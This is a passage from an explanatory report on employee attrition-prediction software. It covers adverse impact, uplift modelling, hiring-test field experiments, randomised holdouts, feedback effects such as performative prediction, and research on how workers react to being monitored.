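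The main weakness of the data is that about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, and some applicants chose not to answer. The researchers did not try to guess the missing answers. They expect their results to understate adverse impact, partly because positions with too few answers dropped out of the analysis. That expectation is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the ratio for a particular position could be too high or too low if applicants who gave their race did better or worse than the rest.

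Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model during development, and the study does not establish why gaps appeared anyway. The people who applied for a job may have differed from those on whom pymetrics had checked the model. The same could happen to an attrition model that a vendor tests on other companies' staff. The study covered applicants, not current employees, so its 10.6% figure doesn't show how often attrition scores have adverse impact, but the same method is easy to apply to those scores. A firm with several kinds of job should calculate the ratio for each one that has enough people in it.

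### Group differences in attrition models

There is much less direct evidence on attrition models. *HR Analytics*, the introduction to a journal's special issue by Edwards, Charlwood and colleagues, summarises a study in which Speer used the records of 894 call-centre workers to model who was likely to leave. Speer compared the model's predictions for men and women, white and Black employees, and younger and older employees, found differences, and discussed ways to adjust the algorithm to reduce them. The concern was that a firm might use the predictions to decide which employees to invest in, and so invest less in some groups.

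Reducing a group difference may make the model less accurate, and a small calculation shows how much this can vary. Suppose a score combines two inputs that are unrelated to each other. Recent pay growth has a correlation of 0.15 with resignation and is similar for women and men. Commuting time has a correlation of 0.20 and is longer for women. If both inputs are on the same scale and have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the correlation between the score and resignation is

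(0.15*w*₁ + 0.20*w*₂) / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²).

The most accurate weights are proportional to the two correlations and give 0.25. Suppose the model with these weights produces the original rates of 50% for women and 70% for men, and the firm always admits the same total number of people to the programme.

| Weight on commuting time | Correlation with resignation | Women who qualify | Men who qualify | Women's impact ratio |
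|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| 40% of full | 0.23 | 55% | 67% | 0.82 |
| None | 0.15 | 61% | 61% | 1.00 |

Cutting the weight on commuting time by more than half lowers accuracy only slightly and raises the adverse-impact ratio above 0.80. Removing it entirely lowers accuracy a lot. The figures will differ for real models, which have many overlapping inputs, but a buyer can ask the vendor for a similar table instead of accepting that an accurate model must produce a gap between groups.

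In hiring, psychologists call this problem the diversity–validity dilemma. Some tests that predict job performance well also produce large group differences. In *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, Rottman et al. (2023) note that earlier statistical remedies typically handled only a few scores per applicant, and they see machine learning as a promising way to extend those remedies to much larger datasets. The hiring-software company HireVue hosts the paper on its website.

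Companies probably hold more evidence on attrition models than they publish. Edwards and colleagues report that all four of them had worked on sophisticated analytics projects that the organisations did not want published widely, for commercial or political reasons. Some employers may fear that publication would expose them to legal claims. Even at Google, which is known for its commitment to personnel analytics, analysts uncovered a potential disparate-impact problem, and the four warn that ambitious analysts could risk their careers by looking for one. The shortage of published adverse-impact results for attrition software is therefore weak evidence that the software has no adverse impact. A buyer can get around some of the secrecy with a contract that requires the vendor to compare outcomes across groups of the buyer's own staff and hand over the results.

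### Adjusting scores by group

A simpler way to get a ratio of 1.0 would be to keep the model and give women a more lenient cut-off, so that 70% of them qualify too. *How to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence (AI) Based Employment Tools from Vendors* tells buyers to be suspicious of vendors who promise to reduce group differences by adjusting scores, because such adjustments are unlawful. The guide does not name a statute, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting the scores of candidates for hiring or promotion, or using different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

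With separate cut-offs, a woman and a man with the same 28% risk of resigning could be classified differently because of their sex. The adjustment also doesn't fix any fault in the model. If women's scores are too high because the model treats parental leave as a sign of disengagement, the firm can correct that input, which also helps any men who took leave. If women really do resign more often, the scores are right, and the firm might do better to find out why.

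Reducing the weight on commuting time, as in the table, is different because the same formula applies to everybody. It may still carry legal risk, since the developer chose the weights after looking at results by sex. Xiang (2022), a legal analysis of technical remedies for algorithmic bias, warns that the law could permit biased algorithms while treating attempts to correct them as illegal discrimination. Xiang's example is a proposed federal housing rule that would have shielded algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they did not use protected characteristics or close substitutes for them. Leaving sex out of an attrition model doesn't guarantee similar results for women and men, because ordinary inputs, such as part-time hours, can differ between them.

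### Objections to the ratio

Raghavan and Kim (2026) argue that treating the four-fifths rule as the definition of discrimination misreads the law, and that the rule is also too crude to be a good measure. It can flag practices that deserve no further scrutiny and miss ones that do. They consider some significance tests more robust, but argue that any test that only compares rates of favourable outcomes shares some of these limitations.

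Failing the four-fifths rule does not prove that an employer broke the law. The Uniform Guidelines themselves say only that a ratio below 0.80 will "generally" be regarded as evidence of adverse impact. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't show whether the procedure was valid or whether a less discriminatory one would have served the employer as well. The rule is still useful as a simple first check that an employer can run every month, as long as nobody treats a ratio of 0.81 as proof that there is no problem. Its standing with federal agencies has become less certain, because a 2025 executive order put disparate-impact claims under scrutiny and a Justice Department opinion followed in 2026.

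A useless score can also pass an adverse-impact check, since even a lottery gives every group about the same selection rate. For this reason, the vendor guide lists a lack of group differences as a possible red flag. It notes that differences are common in valid assessments and are not illegal if the assessment is related to the job. An impact ratio therefore needs to come with evidence of validity.

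A score can also pass an adverse-impact check while predicting accurately for one group and not another. Suppose 60 of the firm's 600 women and 80 of its 800 men will resign this year. The model flags 20% of each group for a retention bonus, so the impact ratio is 1.0, even if the model flags most of the men who will resign and few of the women who will.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 160 |
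| Flagged and resigned | 15 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 25% | 75% |
| Precision | 12.5% | 37.5% |

A random list of 120 women would have included about 12 who resigned, so for women the model is barely better than chance. Most of the men who were thinking of leaving get a bonus, while most of the women in the same position do not. Neither the four-fifths rule nor the z-test on selection rates would reveal this, but a firm that has stored its scores and resignations can calculate sensitivity and precision for each group in a few minutes. These estimates are imprecise when a group has few leavers. With only 60 among the women, the true sensitivity for women could plausibly be between about 16% and 37%.

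## Field experiments on hiring and retention tools

An attrition model that is accurate for every group of employees may still not reduce turnover, because its predictions have no effect unless managers act on them. To find out whether the tool helps, the firm has to compare employees whose managers acted on the scores with similar employees whose managers did not.

### Why an accurate score may not reduce resignations

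Suppose a firm can afford 100 retention offers of $2,000 each. Its attrition model correctly estimates that 100 employees have a 60% risk of resigning this year and another 100 have a 30% risk. The offer would cut the risk to 55% in the first group and to 15% in the second.

| Risk without the offer | Risk with the offer | People kept per 100 offers | Cost per person kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 5 | $40,000 |
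| 30% | 15% | 15 | about $13,300 |

A manager who starts with the highest scores will spend the whole budget on the 60% group and keep 5 people instead of 15. A back-test would miss this problem because the model ranked everybody correctly. The pattern is plausible, since many people at 60% risk may already have accepted another job, while those at 30% may still be deciding. The reverse is also possible, and the scores alone can't show which is true. Risk does limit how many people an offer can keep. If 100 people at 2% risk receive one, it can't keep more than about two of them, because only about two would otherwise leave.

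### Uplift modelling

*Uplift* is the amount by which an action lowers someone's risk of leaving:

uplift = P(leaves without the offer) − P(leaves with the offer).

In the example, the difference is 5 percentage points for the 60% group and 15 for the 30% group. *Uplift modelling* predicts this difference for each person, so the firm can make offers to the people they would influence most. Nobody can observe the same employee both with and without the offer, so the model needs data on similar people who did and did not get it, preferably with the firm choosing at random who did. A simple method is to fit one model to each set of people and take the difference between the two predicted risks.

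Rombaut and Guerry (2020), in *The effectiveness of employee retention through an uplift modeling approach*, used random forests on HR data to estimate how retention strategies from earlier research affected turnover. Compensation and recognition reduced turnover on average, but training and flexibility did not. The model also estimated the effect on each employee, so a firm can describe who responds most to each strategy.

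Estimates like these are easy to get wrong without random assignment. Managers tend to give raises to people they value, who may have better prospects at the firm and stay for that reason, so a model could overestimate how much raises improve retention. If managers send people on courses when they seem bored, training could look useless even though it helps.

Some researchers have tested retention policies only inside a model. Ribes, Touahri and Perthame (2017), in *Employee turnover prediction and retention policies design*, studied about 1,000 employees in one type of job, of whom about 20% resigned each year. They trained a random forest to predict who would leave, then changed the data so that every manager had been in post for less than two years. The predicted share of leavers fell from 41.5% to 32.3%. Moving managers in practice might not have the same effect, because long-serving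 managers may work in departments that people leave for other reasons. The starting figure of 41.5% is also about double the real resignation rate, probably because they trained the model on rebalanced data, which inflates its estimates.

Marketing researchers have better evidence, because a phone company can randomise offers among thousands of customers. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, combined two field experiments with machine learning and found that the customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the best ones to target. The data came from a wireless provider and a membership organisation (Grewal, 2019, *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*). In simulations on both datasets, choosing customers by how they would respond to the offer prevented more departures than choosing them by risk. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* also took into account the cost of the offer and the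 money each customer would bring in afterwards. In two further field experiments, this approach was more profitable than competing models.

An offer can also have negative uplift. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* describes an experiment in which recommending better-suited price plans to some of a phone company's customers made them more likely to leave. One lesson Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Retention Plans Don’t Work* draws from the experiment is that firms should not remind customers that they have options. A career conversation could have the same effect on an employee who had not thought about leaving. But changing jobs is a much bigger step than changing phone companies, so any such effect could be much larger or smaller.

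Uplift is harder to estimate than risk because it is the difference between two uncertain figures. If the firm in the example had tested its offer on 100 people at 30% risk and compared them with 100 similar people who got nothing, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift of 15 points would run from about 4 to 26. For the 60% group it would be about −9 to 19. These intervals overlap too much for the firm to be confident which group to favour. Uplift scores that a vendor offers for a workforce of a few hundred are probably mostly noise.

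### Job tests and length of service

The best studies that measured retention itself are about hiring. *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) studied an American retail chain that introduced a computerised job test in 1,363 stores between June 1999 and June 2000. Applicants answered 100 personality questions at a kiosk, and the store manager received a score colour-coded green, yellow or red. The chain strongly discouraged managers from hiring applicants who scored red, and they made up fewer than 1% of hires.

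Because stores adopted the test at different times, the researchers could compare changes in stores that had it with changes over the same months in stores still using paper forms. They had records for 33,924 hires, 8,363 of whom had taken the test. In the fullest version of the analysis, tested hires stayed about 22 days longer, which raised average tenure by about 12%. Median tenure rose by about 10%. A comparison that ignored differences between stores showed a gain of only 8.8 days, because high-turnover stores hire more people and supplied a disproportionate share of the tested hires.

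Geography, technical infrastructure and internal personnel decisions, rather than random assignment, determined the order in which stores adopted the test. The study is therefore a natural experiment, which relies on differences that researchers did not create. Tenure might have recovered without the test if stores had adopted it just after an unusually bad spell, but the researchers found no such trend in the four months before each store's adoption. Managers might also have skipped the test for favoured candidates, so the researchers compared stores by whether they had adopted the test, regardless of who took it, and the estimate hardly changed.

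Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average, but the racial mix of hires did not change. Tenure rose by about 23 days for both Black and white hires and by about 13 days for Hispanic hires, but this difference could be due to chance.

However, the chain introduced several changes at once. The kiosk also collected permission for a criminal background check, and the manager's report included suggested interview questions and listed problems in the application. The study shows that the whole package worked, but not how much the personality score contributed. The test vendor supplied the data, and Scarborough worked for its parent company, though the agreement's only limit on the conclusions was that they be factually accurate.

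### When managers overrule the score

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, used the same kind of staggered introduction of testing at 15 firms hiring for similar low-skilled service work. Their data covered nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after testing began. With full controls, testing raised tenure by just over 25%. The gain was about 14% for completed periods of employment, the outcome Autor and Scarborough used. The chance of staying at least a year rose by 7.5 percentage points.

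Managers could still hire whomever they wanted. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired an applicant with a yellow score while a green applicant went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among managers at the same location, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time.

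A manager may have made many exceptions because the green applicants were weak. To check this, the researchers compared people hired as exceptions with higher-scoring applicants from the same pool whom a manager passed over and hired in a later month. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance. Managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter tenure to get faster workers, since exceptions were not associated with higher output per hour at the six firms that recorded it.

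This part of the study is weaker than the part on testing, because nobody assigned managers at random to follow or ignore the score. The data also leave out job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks like one who overruled the test. The results held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. The evidence that these managers' judgement made hiring worse is fairly strong for the jobs studied, which involved one simple task and no teamwork.

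### AI-led interviews

The largest randomised experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), varied who interviewed applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Working with the recruiter PSG Global Solutions, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 40,103 of 67,056 applications to an AI voice interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the remaining applicants choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

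Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to be hired and still be in the job a month later, mostly because they received more offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were only 6% more likely to still be there after a month (*p* = 0.036). Together, the 12% and 6% increases roughly account for the overall gain (1.12 × 1.06 ≈ 1.19). A vendor could truthfully advertise "17% better retention" for a tool that mainly led recruiters to hire more people. The 6% difference suggests that recruiters had not simply lowered their standards, since weaker hires would probably have left sooner.

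The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the AI's questions. Recruiters judged the interviews they conducted, while a recruiter who had not spoken to the applicant judged each AI-led interview. Some of the difference could therefore come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the applicant, which a firm can do without buying software. Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted.

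In a revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the hired workers were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, notes that only some hires had performance records. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

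The firm's recruiters had predicted the results badly. In a survey, 48% expected AI interviews to worsen retention and only 13% expected them to improve it. Their error is a good reason to run an experiment even when experienced staff feel sure of the answer.

### From applicants to current staff

A hiring test can reduce turnover just by identifying people who will stay, because the employer then hires them instead of others. An attrition score applies to people who already work there, so the employer also needs something that will persuade them to stay. The 10 to 25% gains in tenure from job tests are therefore very weak evidence of how many resignations an attrition score would prevent. Those gains also come from jobs in which half of new hires left within about 100 days.

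Hoffman and colleagues' finding about managers who overrule hiring scores applies only partly to attrition scores. It is a reason to check whether managers who ignore attrition scores do better or worse than those who follow them. But the managers in that study generally did not supervise the people they hired, while a line manager may know, for example, that a "high-risk" employee has just bought a house nearby. The researchers also expect managers' private knowledge to be more useful in complex jobs.

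Promotion is closer to hiring, because the employer again chooses among candidates. But the firm has already selected these candidates once and seen their work, so a test may add less than it did for outside applicants. The research methods carry over best, since a firm can introduce attrition software site by site, as the retail chain did with its test, or randomise its use, as PSG did with interviews.

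There does not seem to be a published randomised trial in which a firm acted on attrition scores for some employees but not others and then counted resignations. Companies keep much of their HR analytics private, so unpublished trials may exist. A buyer can ask the vendor for one or, if the vendor has none, run its own.

### Running a randomised holdout

In a *randomised holdout*, the firm scores everyone but doesn't act on the scores of a randomly chosen group. Suppose the firm wants to offer career conversations to people the model flags as likely to resign. A computer randomly assigns each flagged person to the action group or the holdout, and managers receive only the names in the action group. After a year, the firm compares the two groups' resignation rates.

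The number of people needed in each group, for 80% power at the 5% significance level, is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the resignation rates without and with the action. To detect a fall from 20% to 15%, *n* is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900.

| Resign without action | Resign with action | People in each group | Workforce needed if the model flags 15% |
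|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 118 | about 1,600 |
| 20% | 15% | 902 | about 12,000 |
| 60% | 55% | 1,529 | about 20,400 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2,000 | about 26,700 |
| 20% | 17.5% | 3,818 | about 50,900 |

The analyst should count everybody in their assigned group, including people whose managers never held the conversation. Leaving them out would bias the comparison, because managers may skip the people who seem most settled or most difficult. If half the managers skip the conversation, though, a 5-point effect shrinks to 2.5 points, and the firm needs about four times as many people to detect it.

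Before the trial starts, the firm should also write down the outcome, the length of the trial and the analysis. Otherwise it may be tempted to stop in whichever month the results look best. Jabarian and Henkel recorded their plan in a public registry, under the title *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025). Resignations in the holdout also show how accurate the model is when nobody acts on its scores.

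This design tests whether the conversations help the people the model flagged, but not whether the model picked them well, since the same conversations might have worked better on other people. To test that, the firm could hold conversations with randomly chosen people at every level of risk and compare the effects. Detecting a 5-point difference between the effects in two equally large risk groups takes about four times as many people in total as detecting a single 5-point effect.

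An even stricter test gives some managers the model's list and asks others to choose the same number of people themselves. Suppose 10% of staff resign when managers choose, and the model's list would keep 5 more people for every 100 on it. If the list covers 15% of staff, overall resignations fall by only 0.75 percentage points, to 9.25%. Detecting that difference takes about 24,000 employees in each group. Few employers could run a test that large, so most claims that software is better than managers at retaining staff will probably remain untested.

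### Contact between the groups

The comparison assumes that the action doesn't affect the holdout, but people in the holdout may hear about it from colleagues. Suppose a retention bonus cuts resignations from 20% to 17% among the people who get it, while resentment raises them to 22% in an equally large holdout. The trial will show a 5-point benefit, but the two groups together lost 19.5%, almost the same as the 20% they would have lost without any bonuses.

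Contact between the groups can also hide a real benefit. A manager who learns to hold good career conversations with the action group may start holding them with everybody, so the holdout improves too and the measured effect shrinks.

A firm can reduce both problems by randomising whole teams or sites instead of individuals. This requires more people, because members of a team tend to leave for shared reasons, such as a bad manager. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the team size and *ρ* is the correlation between teammates' outcomes. With teams of 10 and a *ρ* of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so each group needs about 1,310 people, or 131 teams, instead of 902 people.

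### Ethics

Some managers will object to withholding help from people who may be about to leave. This objection is weaker if nobody knows yet whether the help works, or if the budget covers only half the list, in which case a lottery is at least as fair as a manager's preference. Randomising penalties is much harder to justify. A firm shouldn't dismiss people or cancel their shifts at random to test a ranking tool. It can store the tool's scores and compare them with later performance instead.

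The University of Chicago's ethics committee approved Jabarian and Henkel's experiment. An employer that runs its own trial may have no such committee, but it could ask employee representatives to review the plan. Applicants in the experiment learned at the start of the call that they were talking to an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. Employees deserve similar openness about the use of attrition scores. If they discover a secret trial later, they may trust the firm less than if it had told them it was choosing at random who got a retention offer first. The firm could also promise the control group the same offer after the trial if the offer works.

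### Small employers

A firm with 300 employees that flags 15% of them has 45 people for its trial. If 3 of the 22 people in the holdout resign and none of the 23 in the action group do, Fisher's exact test still gives a p-value of 0.11. At 45 people a year, the firm would need 40 years to collect the 1,800 people needed to detect a fall in the resignation rate from 20% to 15%.

Small employers can get a useful answer only by combining their data. A vendor with 20 such customers, each flagging 90 people a year, could randomise within each firm and have a sample of 1,800 after one year. Vendors are well placed to organise this. Hoffman and colleagues, for example, obtained the records of all 15 firms in their study from a single test provider. Pooling gives an average effect, so an employer with unusual jobs or pay should treat it as a rough guide.

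A firm that can't join such a trial could compare using the software with offering every employee an hour's career conversation. Talking to all 300 employees takes 300 hours of managers' time a year, compared with 45 hours for the flagged group. If the 255 hours saved are worth less than the software's annual price, the firm can talk to everyone instead of buying the software.

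## How predictions and monitoring change the behaviour being predicted

A holdout group gives a firm a record of what happens when nobody acts on the scores, which most users of attrition software lack. Once managers start acting, the year's resignations reflect both the forecast and their response to it. A *feedback effect* is a change in the predicted behaviour caused by the prediction or by somebody's reaction to it. Validation studies hide the scores from managers because feedback effects can make a model look better or worse than it is.

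### Two firms, two misleading results

Suppose two firms each have 1,000 employees and a model that flags 100 of them. In both firms, 10% of the 900 unflagged people resign during the year.

Suppose a firm has a good model for predicting resignations. It flags 100 employees, half of whom would leave if nobody did anything. Managers offer all 100 a bonus, which halves the risk, so 25 leave instead of 50. Anyone who then checks the model against the resignation records will find a precision of 25% and may decide to cancel the vendor's contract.

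The second firm has a poor model. If managers did nothing, 12% of the 100 employees it flags would leave, barely above the rate among their colleagues. But managers see no point in training people who are about to go, so they withdraw training from everyone on the list. The flagged employees notice, and 30 of them leave. The model's precision is now 30%, three times the resignation rate of everybody else, and the vendor can present it as a success, even though 18 of the 30 left because of the list.

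| | Flagged people who would leave if nobody acted | Flagged people who leave after managers act | AUC if nobody acted | AUC after managers act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 50 | 25 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Second firm | 12 | 30 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

A buyer who compared the two firms' results at the end of the year would choose the worse model.

The first firm's forecast is *self-defeating* and the second's is *self-fulfilling*. In both cases the scores change who leaves, whereas contamination by people who have seen the scores and then code the departures changes only how the firm records them. IBM's flagged engineer, who stayed after getting mentoring, may be an example of the first. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of either effect for an attrition model. The arithmetic shows only that the effects would be large if managers' actions had much influence.

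### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out the general theory in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a bank that predicts that a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, but in a performative setting they depend on which model the organisation is using.

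Let *E*(*A*, *B*) be the average error of model *B* on the data that arise while the firm is using model *A*. There are then two different senses in which a model can be the right one:

- Model *S* is *stable* if *E*(*S*, *S*) ≤ *E*(*S*, *M*) for every other model *M*. Given the data that *S* produces, no other model would fit better, so retraining returns *S* again.
- Model *P* is *best after deployment* if *E*(*P*, *P*) ≤ *E*(*M*, *M*) for every other model *M*. The firm compares each model on the data that it would itself produce.

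Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to resignations. Suppose half the staff of a call centre are new and the rest are established, and 60% of the new staff and 40% of the established staff would leave in a year. Managers neglect people with high scores and look after people with low ones, so a person's risk of leaving rises by 2 points for every 10 points their score is above 50%, and falls by 2 for every 10 points below.

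The firm's model first predicts that 60% of new staff will leave. Neglect raises the share who leave to 62%, so the retrained model predicts 62%, which raises the share to 62.4%. After a few rounds the model is stable: it predicts that 62.5% will leave, and 62.5% do. A check would find its forecasts exactly right, although 60% would have left without it.

The best model after deployment, meaning the one with the lowest prediction error, gives new staff a 66.7% chance of leaving and established staff 33.3%, when 63.3% and 36.7% actually leave. Its average squared error is 0.2333, against 0.2344 for the stable model. Its error is lower because its exaggerated scores push the leaving rates further from 50%, which makes behaviour easier to predict. In this example, it also causes more new staff to leave than the stable model does.

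Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions and the data don't react too strongly to changes in the model. If any condition fails, retraining may never settle. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can also settle on a bad model, and gives an artificial example in which the stable model has the highest error after deployment of any model available. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that models that update continually as data arrive converge to stability if their average extra error, compared with the best single model in hindsight, shrinks to zero. A vendor whose product updates itself could therefore truthfully say that its forecasts have stabilised, even if the product is causing employees to leave.

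These results are theorems, and Perdomo and colleagues' experiment was a simulation that started with real credit records and used a formula to determine how applicants responded. Nobody knows how strongly employees respond to a typical attrition model, so a firm can't work out from the theory whether repeatedly retraining its own model will produce a stable one.

### When a model stays accurate and does harm

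Medicine has a closer parallel to the second firm, because doctors also use forecasts to decide who gets help. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. The hospital builds a model of six-month survival and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would benefit go untreated and die sooner, which widens the gap in survival between the two groups, so the model's AUC is as good as before or better.

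The paper works out when this happens in a simple case, where people fall into two groups and the organisation previously treated either everybody or nobody. What a change in AUC means depends on the earlier policy and on who gets help under the new one. Applied to attrition, four of its results are:

| Before the software | How the firm uses the score | AUC afterwards | Effect on resignations |
|---|---|---|---|
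| Nobody got a bonus | Bonus for high scorers only | Falls | Fewer |
| Nobody got a bonus | Bonus for high scorers only | Rises | More |
| Everybody got training | Training for low scorers only | Rises | More |
| Everybody got training | Training for low scorers only | Falls | Fewer |

The first row describes the first firm, and the third row describes the second firm. The second row would apply if the offer backfired, for instance by reminding people that they could leave. The fourth row would apply if the training had been helping people find jobs elsewhere.

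In simulations, some models with a good AUC were harmful even when the treatment helped patients on average, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. This could happen regardless of how well the model had performed on historical data.

The paper also has a result about calibration. If a model's percentages match the outcomes both before and after an organisation starts using it, then using it has not changed those outcomes. Either the organisation treated people as before or the change in treatment had no effect. Suppose 30% of employees with scores near 30% left in the old records, and 30% still leave after a year of retention bonuses. This suggests that the bonuses didn't work, though a vendor might present it as proof that the model is reliable. The inference is less certain in a real firm, where a bonus might keep some people and drive away others in the same score band, or the job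 market might have changed at the same time.

Real attrition models use many inputs, and most firms already helped some employees and not others before they bought the software. The proof doesn't cover those conditions, so the table can guide an investigation but can't settle whether a particular model did harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen care-givers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of care-givers who don't have it. A firm could run an equivalent trial by randomising which managers see the scores.

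### Retraining on last year's decisions

Vendors often retrain models on recent data, and in the first firm this would undo the benefit. Suppose the firm gives bonuses to people with scores above 30% and retrains the model each January on the previous year's records. Those records show that 25% of people like those the model flagged leave. The new model therefore scores them at 25%, nobody gets a bonus, and half of them leave. The following year's model is trained on the 50% rate and flags them again. The share of the group that leaves alternates between 25% and 50%, and the firm may wrongly attribute the changes to the job market.

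Perdomo and colleagues describe an extreme form of the same pattern, where every prediction causes its opposite, so retraining makes the model swing back and forth forever. Training on several years of data at once would slow the swings in the first firm, but it would not show that the bonus caused the low rate.

In the second firm, retraining the model reinforces the error. The records now show that people like those on the list leave at a rate of 30%, so the new model flags them with more confidence. Managers withhold training again, and 30% leave again. The accuracy figures would give no one a reason to investigate.

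Medical researchers know the first firm's problem well. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that prognostic models would be "victims of their own success". The obvious remedy is to record who got a bonus, add this to the training data, and have the model estimate each person's risk without a bonus. Like uplift modelling, this requires data on similar people who got no bonus, and the most reliable way to get it is to withhold the bonus from a small, randomly chosen group.

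*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, lists remedies including a limit on how much a model can change at each retraining and a variant designed to protect underrepresented groups. It also warns that some retraining methods may favour models whose data vary less, which can add bias. These methods are mainly designed to make a model settle, but a firm in the second firm's position needs the opposite.

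### Outcomes that the firm never sees

A related difficulty is the *selective-labels problem*, in which the firm sees outcomes only for the people it selected. The problem is clearest in hiring. The retail chain that Autor and Scarborough studied hired very few applicants with red scores, so its later records contained almost no information about how long those applicants would have stayed.

Suppose a firm has 200 candidates for promotion and promotes the 100 with the best scores. After a year, 80 of them are doing well. The vendor reports that the tool picks successful managers 80% of the time, which is true. But if 80 of the 100 rejected candidates would also have done well, the tool did no better than picking at random, and the firm has no data that would reveal this. Retraining the model on the 100 promoted people doesn't help, because the new data still doesn't include how any rejected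 candidate would have performed in the job.

The standard correction for range restriction is little help here, because it assumes the pattern among rejected candidates that the firm needs to discover. Cases where a manager overruled the score are also a poor guide, because the manager may have promoted a low scorer for a strength the model missed. The firm could instead fill a few places by lottery among low scorers who meet the basic requirements. If it promoted 20 and 16 did well, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%, so the firm would need several rounds to get a useful answer.

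A firm that predicts resignations can see whether each employee stays or goes, including those it didn't flag, but not what flagged employees would have done if managers had left them alone. It also can't know whether the people it dismisses or makes redundant would have resigned. If it uses attrition scores in choosing whom to lay off, the missing outcomes will be those of the people with the highest scores. How much this distorts actual attrition models is unknown, because a firm would have to keep some of those people to find out.

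### How workers react to being monitored

Feedback can also start before any manager acts on a prediction. Many attrition models use data such as survey answers and email activity, and employees who learn this may feel or behave differently. Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring for decades, but their studies almost never included an attrition score.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with a total of 17,512 people. Across 21 of those samples, being monitored had a correlation of 0.19 with stress. If half the people in a study were monitored, that would be a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between the monitored and unmonitored groups. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.05 with performance (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.12), and monitoring with no stated purpose had a correlation of −0.07.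 Neither was distinguishable from zero. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, found a similar pattern in 70 samples. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction, −0.01 with performance and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, such as working less than agreed or wasting the employer's resources. The two analyses differ on satisfaction, which Ravid and colleagues found almost unrelated to monitoring (−0.02). Both suggest that monitoring makes work slightly more stressful without making people more productive.

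Neither analysis covers resignations. Many of the underlying studies also used tasks unlike ordinary work. In one that Siegel and colleagues cite, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably understate the effects of monitoring on satisfaction, stress and performance in real jobs. The field studies are limited too, because they come mostly from call centres, where work is unusually standardised.

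Attrition software uses an algorithm rather than a person to judge employees. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments comparing the two. In two of them, students on a video call thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly monitored them. The feed was just an account the researchers created. Partway through, every group received a message telling them to produce more ideas.

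| | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment on ideas (157 people): ideas per person | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| First experiment on ideas: share who criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| Second experiment on ideas (117 people): ideas per person | 6.18 | 7.74 |
| Second experiment on ideas: share who criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |

The second experiment is stronger because it kept the length of monitoring and the form of the message the same for both groups. Students still produced 20% fewer ideas when supposedly monitored by an AI. They also felt less autonomy, which statistically accounted for the extra criticism but not for the drop in ideas. The reason for the drop is therefore unclear, as is whether it would last beyond a five-minute task.

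### Intentions to quit and actual departures

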